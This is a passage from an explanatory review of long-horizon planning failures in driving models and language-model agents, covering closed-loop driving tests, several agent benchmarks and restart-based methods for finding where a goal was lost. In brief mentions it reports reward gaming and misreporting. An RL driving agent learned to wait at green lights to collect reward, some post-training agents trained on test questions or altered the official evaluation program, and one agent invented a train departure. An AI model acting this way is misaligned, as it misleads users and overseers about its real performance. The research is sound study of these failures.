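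On recorded scenes, four leading models planned 86% to 95% of turns correctly under a strict rule. In closed-loop tests, where a model's driving affects what it sees next, these four and two others passed an average of 36% of turns, even under a more lenient rule.

| Model | AlpaSim, 57 turns | Odyssey, 113 turns | HUGSIM, 99 turns from 8 starts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
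| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The replayed human drives fail some turns on HUGSIM because they cannot react to the extra cars the simulator inserts. Models also tended to do best on the simulator their developers had used. The five models whose developers had used one of the simulators, including Gao and colleagues' own model, passed 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the others.

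Recorded scenes make turning look easy. In about half of NAVSIM's turn samples, the car is already turning when the plan begins, so the model only has to continue. A plan that goes straight at the start of a turn can also score well, because the car rarely leaves the road within 4 seconds. In one sample, the human driver turned 50 degrees to the right, while a version of the model garage that received no route planned to go almost straight and scored 0.95 out of 1.

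The same version shows how little NAVSIM tests whether a model follows the route. Without route information, garage's score fell by less than half a point out of 100. In closed loop, the share of turns it passed fell by 7 to 29 percentage points. A model can therefore do very well on recorded scenes while hardly using route information.

A car that fails one turn may also never reach the later ones. On Odyssey, whose routes last up to 100 seconds, the six released models each failed to reach between 16% and 40% of the junctions. In seven out of ten of these cases, the simulator had ended the drive because the car had left the route, usually at an earlier junction. A real car could calculate a new route, so part of this loss comes from the rules of the test. But the loss doesn't appear in scores for individual plans, because every recorded scene puts the car back on the correct road.

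### Small errors of heading

The most common failure was leaving the road, which ended between 38% and 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator. In the cases Gao and colleagues examined closely, the car had begun the correct turn and then failed to fix a small error in its direction. They did not diagnose short-sighted route choice, although the earlier results might suggest it.

They reached this diagnosis by comparing pairs of attempts at the same turn, one successful and one failed. On HUGSIM, they started each model from eight slightly different positions and speeds. Ten metres before the junction, four out of five attempts were heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, but two out of five of those still failed. Before the junction, the failed attempt was further off course than the successful one in about half of the pairs, but five metres into the junction, it was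 further off in 82%.

The researchers then rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, which made the three models they tested fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm made almost no difference. In another test, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically 1 or 2 degrees. The models then passed 36 of the turns, compared with 3 when the researchers rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction.

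The correction relies on the human driver's path, which a car on the road does not have, so it identifies the fault without fixing it. Replanning more often would not fix it either, because infrequent replanning did not explain the failures. If each new plan corrects too little of the error, the car can drift off the road however often it replans.

Some failures look more like losing the route. WA-JEPA failed to take the turn at all in 42% of its AlpaSim attempts, and DrivoR in 22% of its HUGSIM attempts. The experiments with heading errors covered only a few models and do not explain why a model drives straight instead of turning.

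Gao and colleagues also tested whether training could help, by adjusting 5% of the parameters in a lane-keeping model not designed for turns. Learning from recordings of human drivers raised the model's success rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. They then let the model drive and labelled each situation it got into with a path back to the correct lane, a method called DAgger, which raised the rate to 76%. On the other two simulators, where they had not trained the model, the two stages together raised the rate from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without the labelled examples from its own driving, the share of turns the model passed was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each simulator.

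Training on artificial mistakes helped much less. The researchers pushed the car off course at junctions and trained the model to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a model trained for equally long without the new data recovered from 14. But its ordinary turns did not improve on any simulator and got worse on HUGSIM. The model had learned to steer by the route on the map, which on Odyssey can lie metres away from the correct lane. Of 12 Odyssey turns it had driven without trouble before this training, it now managed 2 with the simulator's rough route and 11 with an accurate one.

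### Why a car can keep waiting

A car can also fail to make progress because it never starts. In *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three models that write out a planned path piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Greedy decoding, the usual method, always adds the most likely next piece.

Suppose a car is at a stop sign, and in each of the next five seconds the model gives it a 30% chance of starting and a 70% chance of waiting. Waiting is likelier every time, so greedy decoding produces a plan in which the car never moves. But the model gives the car only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of waiting all five seconds. The other 83% is spread over plans in which the car starts at different times, and greedy decoding finds none of them. Choosing the likeliest next step leads the planner to a bad plan in the same way as choosing the lowest fare in the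 hearing example.

Bao and colleagues examined 82 recorded scenes in which the car was stationary and human raters preferred a plan in which it started moving. With greedy decoding, the three models failed to start in 84%, 41% and 43% of these scenes. The models had not learned to stay put at stop signs from the training data, since 68% of the recorded drivers at stop signs moved off within five seconds.

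To fix this, the researchers drew 16 plans at random from each model and trained a small program to choose among these and the greedy plan. Failed starts fell to 17%, 21% and 30%. But in the 22 scenes where the car should have waited, the share of plans that started anyway rose from 5–14% to 27–36%. Starting wrongly at a junction can be far worse than waiting too long, so fewer failed starts do not by themselves make the car safer. The method also takes more than four times as long, which is too slow for real driving.

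These results come from recorded scenes, so they do not show whether a car would keep waiting. It might start moving as soon as the scene changed, or wait again in every new plan. In Gao and colleagues' closed-loop tests, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled in 30% of its attempts on HUGSIM. Bao and colleagues studied a further-trained version of that model, but the HUGSIM stalls may have a different cause.

Roach earned points at every step for driving at the ideal speed, which was zero at a red light. Early in training, it learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because it would earn more points when the light turned red again, without risking a collision. In many training runs, this behavior later disappeared, but the cars still slowed down as they approached a green light. CaRL's reward removes the incentive to wait, because a stationary car completes none of its route.

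### What carries over to software agents

The lane-change calculation applies to any agent that can estimate how long a mistake would take to repair. Suppose an agent can save 2 minutes by skipping a backup before it changes a database. If the change damages the data once in 200 times and rebuilding it takes 10 hours, skipping the backup adds an average of 3 minutes of repair time, so the agent should make the backup. If nobody can rebuild the data, the agent has no repair time to put into the calculation, as with the last ferry.

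Software agents face this second case more often. A car that takes a wrong turn can usually still arrive, because most roads connect to other roads, but an agent may be unable to undo a sent message or a deleted file. The car's router also has a map of every lane and an estimate of how often lane changes succeed, while an agent in an unfamiliar company's systems may have neither. But an agent can often stop and think, or try an action on a copy first, which a car in the fast lane can't do.

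Agents tested on records of successful runs may show the same kind of gap that self-driving cars show between recorded scenes and closed-loop driving. If a developer shows an agent the first half of an expert's work and checks only its next action, the agent always starts from a state the expert has kept in good order. The developer cannot see what the agent does after its own first mistake, or how many later steps it would never reach. The gap may differ in size for agents, because a steering error of a few degrees has no obvious counterpart in a sequence of commands.

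Training on an agent's own mistakes is harder to transfer from driving to AI agents. Gao and colleagues could label every situation their car got into with a path back to the lane. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file has no such path, so the useful lesson concerns the last step before the deletion, which a trainer first has to identify.

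## What long tasks reveal about language-model agents

Most benchmarks for long tasks record only how a run ended, so an agent that put the goal out of reach early gets the same score as one that failed while the goal was still reachable. The rules of a test help distinguish these failures because they determine whether any action can make the goal unreachable. In several well-known tests of long-range planning, almost no action can do this.

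### Long tasks without dead ends

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces the puzzle game Sokoban to a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The model receives the map and has to write out every move in advance. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors, became less accurate beyond about 25 moves and almost always failed on the longest corridors.

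No move in these corridors can make a level unsolvable. The player cannot get past the box, so it can only push the box towards the goal or walk back, and the box cannot overshoot because the corridor ends at the goal. An agent that could watch the board would solve every level with a step-wise greedy policy of moving towards the goal until the box arrived.

Monti and colleagues think the models mainly miscounted the squares. If each square brings a small chance of losing count, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the corridor's length. The scoring also requires an answer to match the correct sequence exactly, so one extra push against the end wall counts as a failure, even though it would change nothing in the ordinary game. Access to a conventional planner helped GPT-5-mini only modestly, because the model still had to describe the corridor to the planner and often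 got the length wrong.

The results therefore show a counting problem in older and smaller reasoning models. The stronger models that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved some ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which do contain dead ends.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find another route when their tools stop working. The agent answers 327 questions about a simulated retail business using a library of 1,665 tools, which it can search but not read in full. On each turn, it searches for tools, calls one or gives its final answer. Every question takes at least five calls, and later calls use the results of earlier ones.

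In the harder version, the researchers replace some of the tools the agent needs. A substitute may return an error message, return nonsense (such as a refund status of "tuna") or do a related but different job. At least one complete route to the answer always remains. GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions when no tools were replaced, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score with no tools replaced, at 77.1%.

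The researchers choose which tools to block before the run starts, and the remaining tools only look things up, so the agent cannot cut off a path to the answer by calling the wrong tool. It can put the goal out of reach only by submitting a wrong answer or using up its 100 turns. GPT-5.4 averaged 23 turns when no tools were blocked, so the limit was rarely a problem in those runs.

Liu and colleagues call the most common type of failure "irrecoverable drift". The agent makes some progress, then makes a call that doesn't help and never makes progress again. This accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocking. Here "irrecoverable" means only that the agent didn't recover, since a route was still open. Before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward. P* was still high, but the agent's own probability of success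 was low.

### Correct parts and failed plans

The tasks in *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the hearing example. In the travel tasks, the agent plans a trip of two to seven days to the minute and draws up a full budget. In the shopping tasks, it fills a basket that meets the user's wishes at the lowest total price. It has to look up the trains, opening hours, stock and coupons itself.

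Early choices limit later ones in both the travel and shopping tasks. An expensive hotel uses up money for the rest of the trip, and a flight with two free seats is useless to a party of four. In the shop, a more expensive item can qualify the whole basket for a coupon that lowers the total. An agent that picks the cheapest version of each item will then choose the wrong basket, just as ranking flights by fare led to the wrong ticket.

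A program checks whether each travel plan is feasible in eight respects, including times, routes and costs, and whether it meets all of the user's personal requirements. A plan counts as correct only if it passes every check. All four models in the table reasoned before answering.

| Model | Feasibility score | Met all personal requirements | Whole plan correct | Expected if failures were independent |
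|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 2% |

Independent errors alone would produce a slightly larger gap between the partial scores and the whole-plan score than the actual one. If GPT-5.2 passed each of the eight checks 88.5% of the time and met the personal requirements 83.3% of the time, all independently, 31% of its plans (0.885⁸ × 0.833) would be correct, slightly below the actual figure. Zhang and colleagues, however, interpret the gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct actions into a coherent plan.

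Their reading of 140 runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed is better evidence. The most common faults were in the plan as a whole, such as overlapping appointments or a poor combination of coupons. They counted 101 of these in 80 travel runs and 52 in 60 shopping runs, and one run could contain several. In travel, the next most common fault was failing to respect limits that the user had not mentioned but the agent could have discovered, such as the number of seats left.

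None of these travel failures is a goal loss while the agent is still planning, because it books nothing and can replace a hotel at any time before it submits the plan. It can make up to 400 tool calls, and GPT-5.2, which scored best, made about 224 per travel task. A bad plan would put the goal out of reach only if somebody then paid for it. The score also doesn't show when a plan went wrong. The next section addresses that question with the PIVOT analysis of failed DeepPlanning runs.

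The scores date from January 2026. Travel accuracy had nearly doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### A company that can go bankrupt

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by having it run a simulated company for a year. The agent starts with 200,000 dollars and eight employees, whom it cannot dismiss. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward. It must pay wages every month, and the run ends if the company's funds fall below zero.

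The early choice of clients has lasting effects. Each contract the company completes builds trust with that client and slightly reduces trust with every other client. Greater trust gives access to better contracts with a client and can eventually halve the work on later ones. Completing work in a field, such as data engineering, raises the company's standing there and opens up better-paid contracts.

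About a third of the contracts come from clients who at least triple the work after the agent accepts. The company then almost always misses the deadline, which costs it 35% of the advertised fee. These clients pay well and nothing identifies them in advance, so the agent has to notice whose contracts keep failing.

He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Only these three reliably ended above the starting sum. Two others made a profit on average, and seven ended below $200,000. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy. Results began to diverge after about 60 simulated days, by which time the best models had concentrated on one or two clients.

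A company cannot recover from bankruptcy, and it may have been beyond saving for some time before that. Under the default settings, eight employees cost very roughly 47,000 dollars a month. A company with that payroll, 30,000 dollars in cash and no contract that will pay before payday is already beyond saving, although the agent can keep assigning staff as usual.

An analyst could find out when the user's goal went out of reach by restarting runs from saved points, since the same actions always have the same results in this simulation. The final balance does not show when this happened. Neither does the date on which the models' results diverged, because a company behind in March may still recover by December.

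The runs that survived with little money had no goal to lose, because the agent's instructions are to earn as much as possible, without any target. A company that ends the year with 150,000 dollars has done worse than one that ends with a million, but has not failed. If the user had asked for a profit, the same run would be a failure and might contain a goal loss.

### Agents that extend their own code

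Programmers often have to extend a program in ways they did not foresee. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this with 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The program has to handle only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, then more complex patterns, and finally Go, Rust and Java as well. An agent that starts by building Python's rules into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent receives its earlier code but not the conversation that produced it, and it never sees the benchmark's tests.

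GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the 196 stages. No model got through a whole problem without a failure. When only the new stage's tests are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages, so at about 26 stages it added the new features correctly but failed an earlier test. It had either never met that earlier requirement or had since broken it.

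The code also became harder to work with. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages.

This is only weak evidence that early design choices limited later work, because the later stages may be harder. *SlopCodeBench* does not compare its agents with agents that started the same stage from better code. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) partly controls for this difficulty by giving agents the same final requirements either all at once or in stages.

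One result counts against the idea. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, the share of complexity in its most complex functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Over three to eight stages, tidier code evidently did not make the program easier to extend correctly, though it might over a longer period.

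Stronger evidence comes from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), which compares an agent's work on a task starting from code that the project's developers had changed with its work on the same task starting from code it had changed itself. In one case, the agent first had to make a scheduling program work under a newer version of Python. Its fix passed the tests but repaired only the code they checked, while the developers' fix repaired the whole module.

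Later additions to the project relied on the broader fix. The agent then had to let users end a range of weekdays with Sunday, a feature unrelated to the first change. It succeeded when it built on the developers' code but failed when it built on its own code. In a second case, the agent copied faulty logic from its earlier change into new code, which then failed for the same reason.

Even here, the agent could still have reached the goal by repairing its earlier fix or, with enough time, rewriting the program. Bad early choices made success less likely and increased the work required. But if a user needs every release to work, a single faulty release that customers have already installed puts that goal permanently out of reach.

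### Strategy lock-in

An agent can also waste a long run by improving an approach it should have abandoned. Lim, Huang and colleagues studied this in agents that train other language models in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026). Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on general text into one that follows instructions or solves problems. The study used the benchmark PostTrainBench, in which an agent gets a small untuned model, a graphics processor and ten hours to make the model as good as possible at a given test.

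Lim and colleagues distinguish an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the training method, the data source and the order of the training stages. Everything else, including learning rates, data formats and bug fixes, is execution. The two most important methods here are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for correct solutions.

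Researchers analysed 1,338 runs across seven tests, four small models and three agent programs. The agents executed their strategies competently and improved the small models on every test, but they chose those strategies mainly by habit. In the runs where the researchers could identify the first strategy, Claude Code started with supervised fine-tuning of the whole model 72% of the time. Codex started with a version that trains only a small set of added parameters 90% of the time. This difference held for every combination of test and small model.

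Once training had begun, the agents almost never changed strategy. Only 74 (2.1%) of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next involved a new strategy. The agent changed the training method in 35 of these, the data source in 38, and the sequence of stages in one.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers could compare data sources in only 1,401 of the transitions. If the agents changed sources equally often in the rest, the overall rate would be about 3.7%, which is still low.

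An agent that starts with a good strategy should keep it, so a low switching rate is not in itself a fault. It is more telling when the strategy is clearly failing. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition math problems, the trained models solved almost nothing, yet even Claude Code, which switched most often there, changed strategy in only 10.6% of transitions. Switching did not always help. In one run, a change of method raised the model's win rate in a writing test from about 8% to 16.7%, but in another run a similar change lowered the score.

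### Experience, extra reasoning and human review

Lim and colleagues then looked for what would make an agent change its strategy. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to train one small model for three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AIME 2025.

To test whether the agent lacked experience, the researchers gave it a journal for its results, a library of practical advice and a second agent that evaluated each trained model and suggested improvements. This helped a great deal with execution, and the average score rose from 64.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 32.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. But the agent did not change its strategy. Across one run for each test, it adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

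Many of these suggestions were repeats, so the agent did not make 21 independent refusals. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The agent wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of its original approach.

More reasoning brought diminishing returns. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens the agent used, and the last 11 million or so added 2.1 percentage points. On AIME 2025, the agent solved one more problem with about 14 million extra tokens, which could be chance. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because Lim and colleagues tracked how many tokens the agents used instead of varying the amount of reasoning and keeping everything else fixed.

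A human reviewer who approved the plan before training could change the agent's strategy, but the agent still got stuck tuning the new one. For AIME 2025, the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, and the reviewer asked it to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning instead. The agent did this competently and dropped an unnecessary first stage on its own. It got its best result early, then spent the rest of the run adjusting settings, sometimes repeating attempts that its journal already listed as failures.

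Finally, the researchers took one completed run for each test and resumed it twice from a point partway through, each time with as much time left as the original run had at that point. In one continuation, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy. In the other, they told it to switch to a specific strategy, which included reinforcement learning in every test.

| Test | Agent's original continuation | Told to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
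|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The named strategy raised the GSM8K score by 17.44 points. A general request to reconsider did not help because the agent kept choosing supervised fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent has the skill and resources it needs but does not decide to reopen its strategy.

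The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Each test had only one run per condition, and the researchers chose the branching points and the new strategies after they had seen how the runs ended. The GSM8K run was also unusually poor. Separate runs with the same journal, advice and evaluator averaged 77.3%, so the instruction improved the run without bringing it up to the usual level. On HumanEval, the redirected run only matched the usual average of 62.8%.

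Unlike the final scores, these branches still show that a better result was reachable at the branching point.

Under a time limit, this kind of lock-in can put the user's goal out of reach. In the AIME run, the agent had 4 hours and 56 minutes left when it switched strategies, and the new strategy took about three and a half hours. If it had continued with the old strategy for another hour and a half, it could no longer have completed the same training. For a user who wanted a model that solves two of the problems, an ordinary series of small adjustments could have used up the time needed for the only strategy known to work.

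Lim and colleagues did not use newer models for these tests because the models' preliminary results were erratic or invalid. Claude Fable 5 scored 54.3% on HumanEval in one run, against an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 without help. In another run, it spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training and had 83 minutes left for training and evaluation. In some runs, the agent trained on test questions or altered the official evaluation program. An agent that does this is pursuing a high score instead of the user's goal, which is a different failure from lock-in.

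### A system designed to change strategy

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system built to overcome this lock-in. Before training starts, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists strategies that might suit the task. Three other agents then propose an experiment, run it and analyse the result. Each experiment changes only one component of an earlier one, such as the data or the training method, so the system can attribute an improvement to that change.

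TrainExplorer changed its training method or data source in 37.5% of transitions, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's rate is not comparable with the 2.1% that Lim and colleagues found, because the studies covered different models and defined a change differently. TrainExplorer's rate is high partly by design, since every experiment has to change a component and a new data source counts as a change of strategy.

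The benchmark's overall score gives more weight to tests on which ordinary post-training brings smaller gains.

| Agent | Language model behind it | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |

With the same language model, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code. It still scored well below the developers' own post-trained versions of the small models, which reached 51.1 points.

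It is not clear how much of the gain came from changing strategy. In tests with one small model, the full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule of changing one component at a time. Both parts helped, but the planning stage supplies knowledge as well as alternatives, and the comparison does not include the switch rates of the reduced versions.

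Better models have raised the scores without any such system. Codex scored nearly twice as high with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.4, so some of the poor results in Lim and colleagues' 1,338 runs would probably not recur today. It is unknown whether the newer models also reconsider their strategies more often, because better execution alone can raise a score.

### Tool errors, lost context and weak knowledge

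These failures could have simpler causes than poor planning, such as tool errors. In PlanBench-XL, accuracy collapsed when the researchers deliberately introduced them. Silent errors did more harm than those reported by an error message, presumably because the agent had less reason to look for another route. When tools failed silently, 12.0% of the agents' calls used a value from an unreliable tool, compared with 9.7% when the tools returned an error message.

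Some models also misused tools that worked. More than half of GPT-5.4 Mini's calls were invalid, and it answered only 3% of the questions. But tool errors don't explain all the failures, because fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's calls were invalid and it still failed on 23% of the questions when nothing was blocked.

Lost context is a plausible cause of failure in YC-Bench (He et al.), where the agent sees only its last 20 turns and the notes it has chosen to keep. Note-taking was the best predictor of success, but that may be because better models take better notes. The pattern also has exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 20 times as many notes per turn as Gemini 3 Flash but ended with about a quarter as much money.

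An agent can write down a rule and still break it, as Sonnet did in one run. On turn 7, it wrote that it should take one contract at a time and first check whether the deadline was feasible. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without checking any of them. The note was still in its prompt, but so was an instruction from the researchers to run several tasks at once when possible, which may partly explain the lapse. That instruction does not explain a lapse by Grok 4.20, which noted that the company was running out of money and then, with six days of funds left, accepted a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one.

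Showing the agents more of their history did not solve the problem. Of the four models He and colleagues tested, three earned most when they could see 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each did worse when shown more turns beyond its best setting. In PlanBench-XL, after an agent had gone off course, a useful tool reappeared in its recent search results in 42.5% of cases without blocking and 53.4% with blocking, but the agent often ignored it. Forgetting may still have contributed to the cases in which no useful tool reappeared.

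Weak knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause of strategy lock-in. The training agents had the technical skill to use reinforcement learning, since they could carry it out when told to, and on HumanEval the agent had already written the program for it. But they may not have known that reinforcement learning would work better. Telling an agent to use a specific, good alternative both gives it this knowledge and makes the decision for it, while asking it to reconsider does neither.

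The evaluator repeatedly suggested the alternative strategy, and the agent still didn't try it. This is the best evidence that missing knowledge was not the only problem, although an agent may have good reason to treat another agent's suggestion as less binding than a user's instruction. A better test would give the agent several plausible strategies, require it to try a second one briefly, and then let it choose. If it returned to its first strategy even after the second had done better, missing knowledge could not explain the lock-in.

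## Finding the step at which the goal was lost

DeepPlanning's scores show that a travel plan failed, but not at which step it went wrong. An analyst can find the exact step with a complete model of the environment, which lists the facts that make up a state and the preconditions and effects of every action. After each action, a planner can search the model for a route from the new state to the goal.

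*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The search tries every possible action from the current state, adds each new state to a list and continues from there until it finds a goal state. If it runs out of new states first, it returns NOPLAN, which proves that R is 0. If it runs out of computing budget, it returns LIMIT, and R could be 0 or 1.

The analyst can find the goal loss without searching from every state, because R cannot return to 1 after the loss. A search from the middle of the run shows which half contains the loss, and each further search halves the remaining part. Seven searches are enough for a run of 100 actions. In the hearing example, a search from just before the 310-dollar purchase returns a plan, and one from just after it returns NOPLAN.

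Agents are poor at making this judgement themselves. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four language models on 50 tasks described in ordinary language, such as moving patients between hospital beds, while a hidden formal model checked every action. Ten of the tasks were impossible from the start. The language models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), though they called a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. The four were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. None of them reasons at length, so newer models may do better. The study also did not measure whether agents notice when a solvable task becomes impossible partway through, though its formal model could have detected this.

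### Restarting a failed run

Most websites, codebases and companies have no such model. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, used a language model in place of the planner. Their resumption probe works as follows:

1. It keeps the first k steps of a failed run exactly as recorded, including what the tools returned.
2. A fixed model, the resumer, continues from there. Nobody tells it what went wrong.
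3. A check shows whether the new plan meets the requirement that the original plan broke.
4. The researchers repeat this for other values of k. The last k from which the resumer succeeds marks the lock-in point.

They applied the probe to failed travel plans from DeepPlanning and compared it with a simpler check for conflicts between the finished plan and either the user's requests or the tool outputs. The simpler check found a conflict in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had already looked up the correct value and wrote the wrong one only when it assembled the final plan.

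The probe located the problem earlier. Of the 20 runs it could label, 4 became irrecoverable at the first step, only 2 at the last, and 14 somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors become irrecoverable early, even though they appear late.

A DeepPlanning agent books nothing while it plans, so R is still 1 at the lock-in point, and "irrecoverable" is too strong a word for these runs. In one of the paper's repaired runs, a search for a train leaving between 6:00 and 7:00 returned only a 16:30 departure, and the agent invented a 6:40 train, which spoiled the schedule for the whole first day. But when the agent learned which requirements the plan had broken, it searched again and rebuilt both days, raising its score from 0.19 to 0.88 out of 1. The lock-in point therefore marks when the resumer stops recovering without help.

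### Where the reasoning went, and how PIVOT repairs a plan

Assembling the final plan is the hardest part of a travel task, because the agent has to fit more than 20 tool results into one schedule. It is also where the agents reasoned least. With the models' standard reasoning mode, all the separate reasoning came in the first turn, and 99.2% of the steps that wrote a final plan contained none. The models used an average of about 230 of the 1,024 reasoning tokens they were allowed, so raising the limit to 3,072 brought no consistent improvement.

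PIVOT, the repair method the paper is named after, makes the agent reason at more points. The agent writes a plan before using any tools and compares its progress with the plan after every three rounds of tool calls. When it finds a step that the evidence contradicts, it keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. It accepts the new version only if it judges that version better than the old one, and it checks the finished plan against every requirement. With the same diagnosis, building on the existing run scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from the user's request.

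Finding the faulty step contributed less than the final check. Across five models, travel scores fell by an average of 4.2 points without the part that locates the error and by 13.3 points without the final check.

PIVOT's results depend heavily on whether the agent must judge for itself that a plan is wrong, as it does in the self-judged version. In the "oracle" version, the benchmark's scoring program lists for the agent the requirements it has missed, but doesn't show how to meet them. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. GAIA is a set of general questions that require web searches and other tools.

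| Task | Ordinary agent | PIVOT, self-judged | PIVOT, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (composite score) | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping (baskets correct) | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
| GAIA (questions correct) | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

In the shopping tasks, the agent could repair nearly every basket once it knew what was wrong, but it rarely found the fault by itself. The oracle may have helped partly by showing the agent when to stop, because the agent could keep revising until its answer passed the scoring program. Exact feedback helped less on GAIA, where the agent had often never found the information it needed. An agent working for a real user has no scoring program, so the self-judged results are a better guide to what it would achieve.

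### What a failed restart proves

A successful restart is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a resumer reaches the goal from step k even once, a route existed at step k. If it fails, the goal may be out of reach, or the resumer may be too weak to find the route. The last successful restart therefore marks the earliest point at which the goal could have been lost, and a better resumer can move that point later but not earlier.

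Restarts can fail even when nothing in the world has changed. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to competition mathematics problems at ten places and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples shown, the model usually succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The answer was still within reach, because the model could always discard the written solution and start again, but it kept following a wrong approach.

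The same thing happens to agents that use tools. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, that was fixing reported bugs in open-source software. They estimated the agent's chance of success after each step, given the steps it had left. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, and the step responsible was usually one where the agent only read something and drew a wrong conclusion from it.

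In 30 of these runs, Shen and colleagues picked a point where starting over looked better than continuing, and limited new attempts to the number of steps the failed run had left. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The task was evidently still achievable in many of these runs, so the agent's own probability of success had dropped, not P*.

To tell whether the goal was already out of reach or the run's history misled the agent, an analyst can restart from the same point with two agents. Both receive the saved files, accounts and budget, but only the first also receives the full history of the run. The second is ideally a stronger model. If only the second succeeds, the goal was still reachable and the history had misled the first. If both fail many times, the goal was more likely lost, but only a complete search or a specific obstacle,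 such as too little money, can prove it.

### How many restarts are enough

Each restart either succeeds or fails, so an estimate from n restarts has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/n), where V is the true chance of success. If V is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten restarts and 5 with a hundred. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a 25% chance of success.

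PIVOT's probe is therefore imprecise when it uses a single restart per step. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the resumer, one restart per step came within one step of the majority label in 63% of cases. Lucky successes also distort the result. If the resumer has only a 5% chance of success from each of the last 20 steps, it will succeed from at least one of them 64% of the time, which moves the measured lock-in point close to the end of the run. That success proves the goal was reachable, but it hides the point at which the agent's chances fell sharply.

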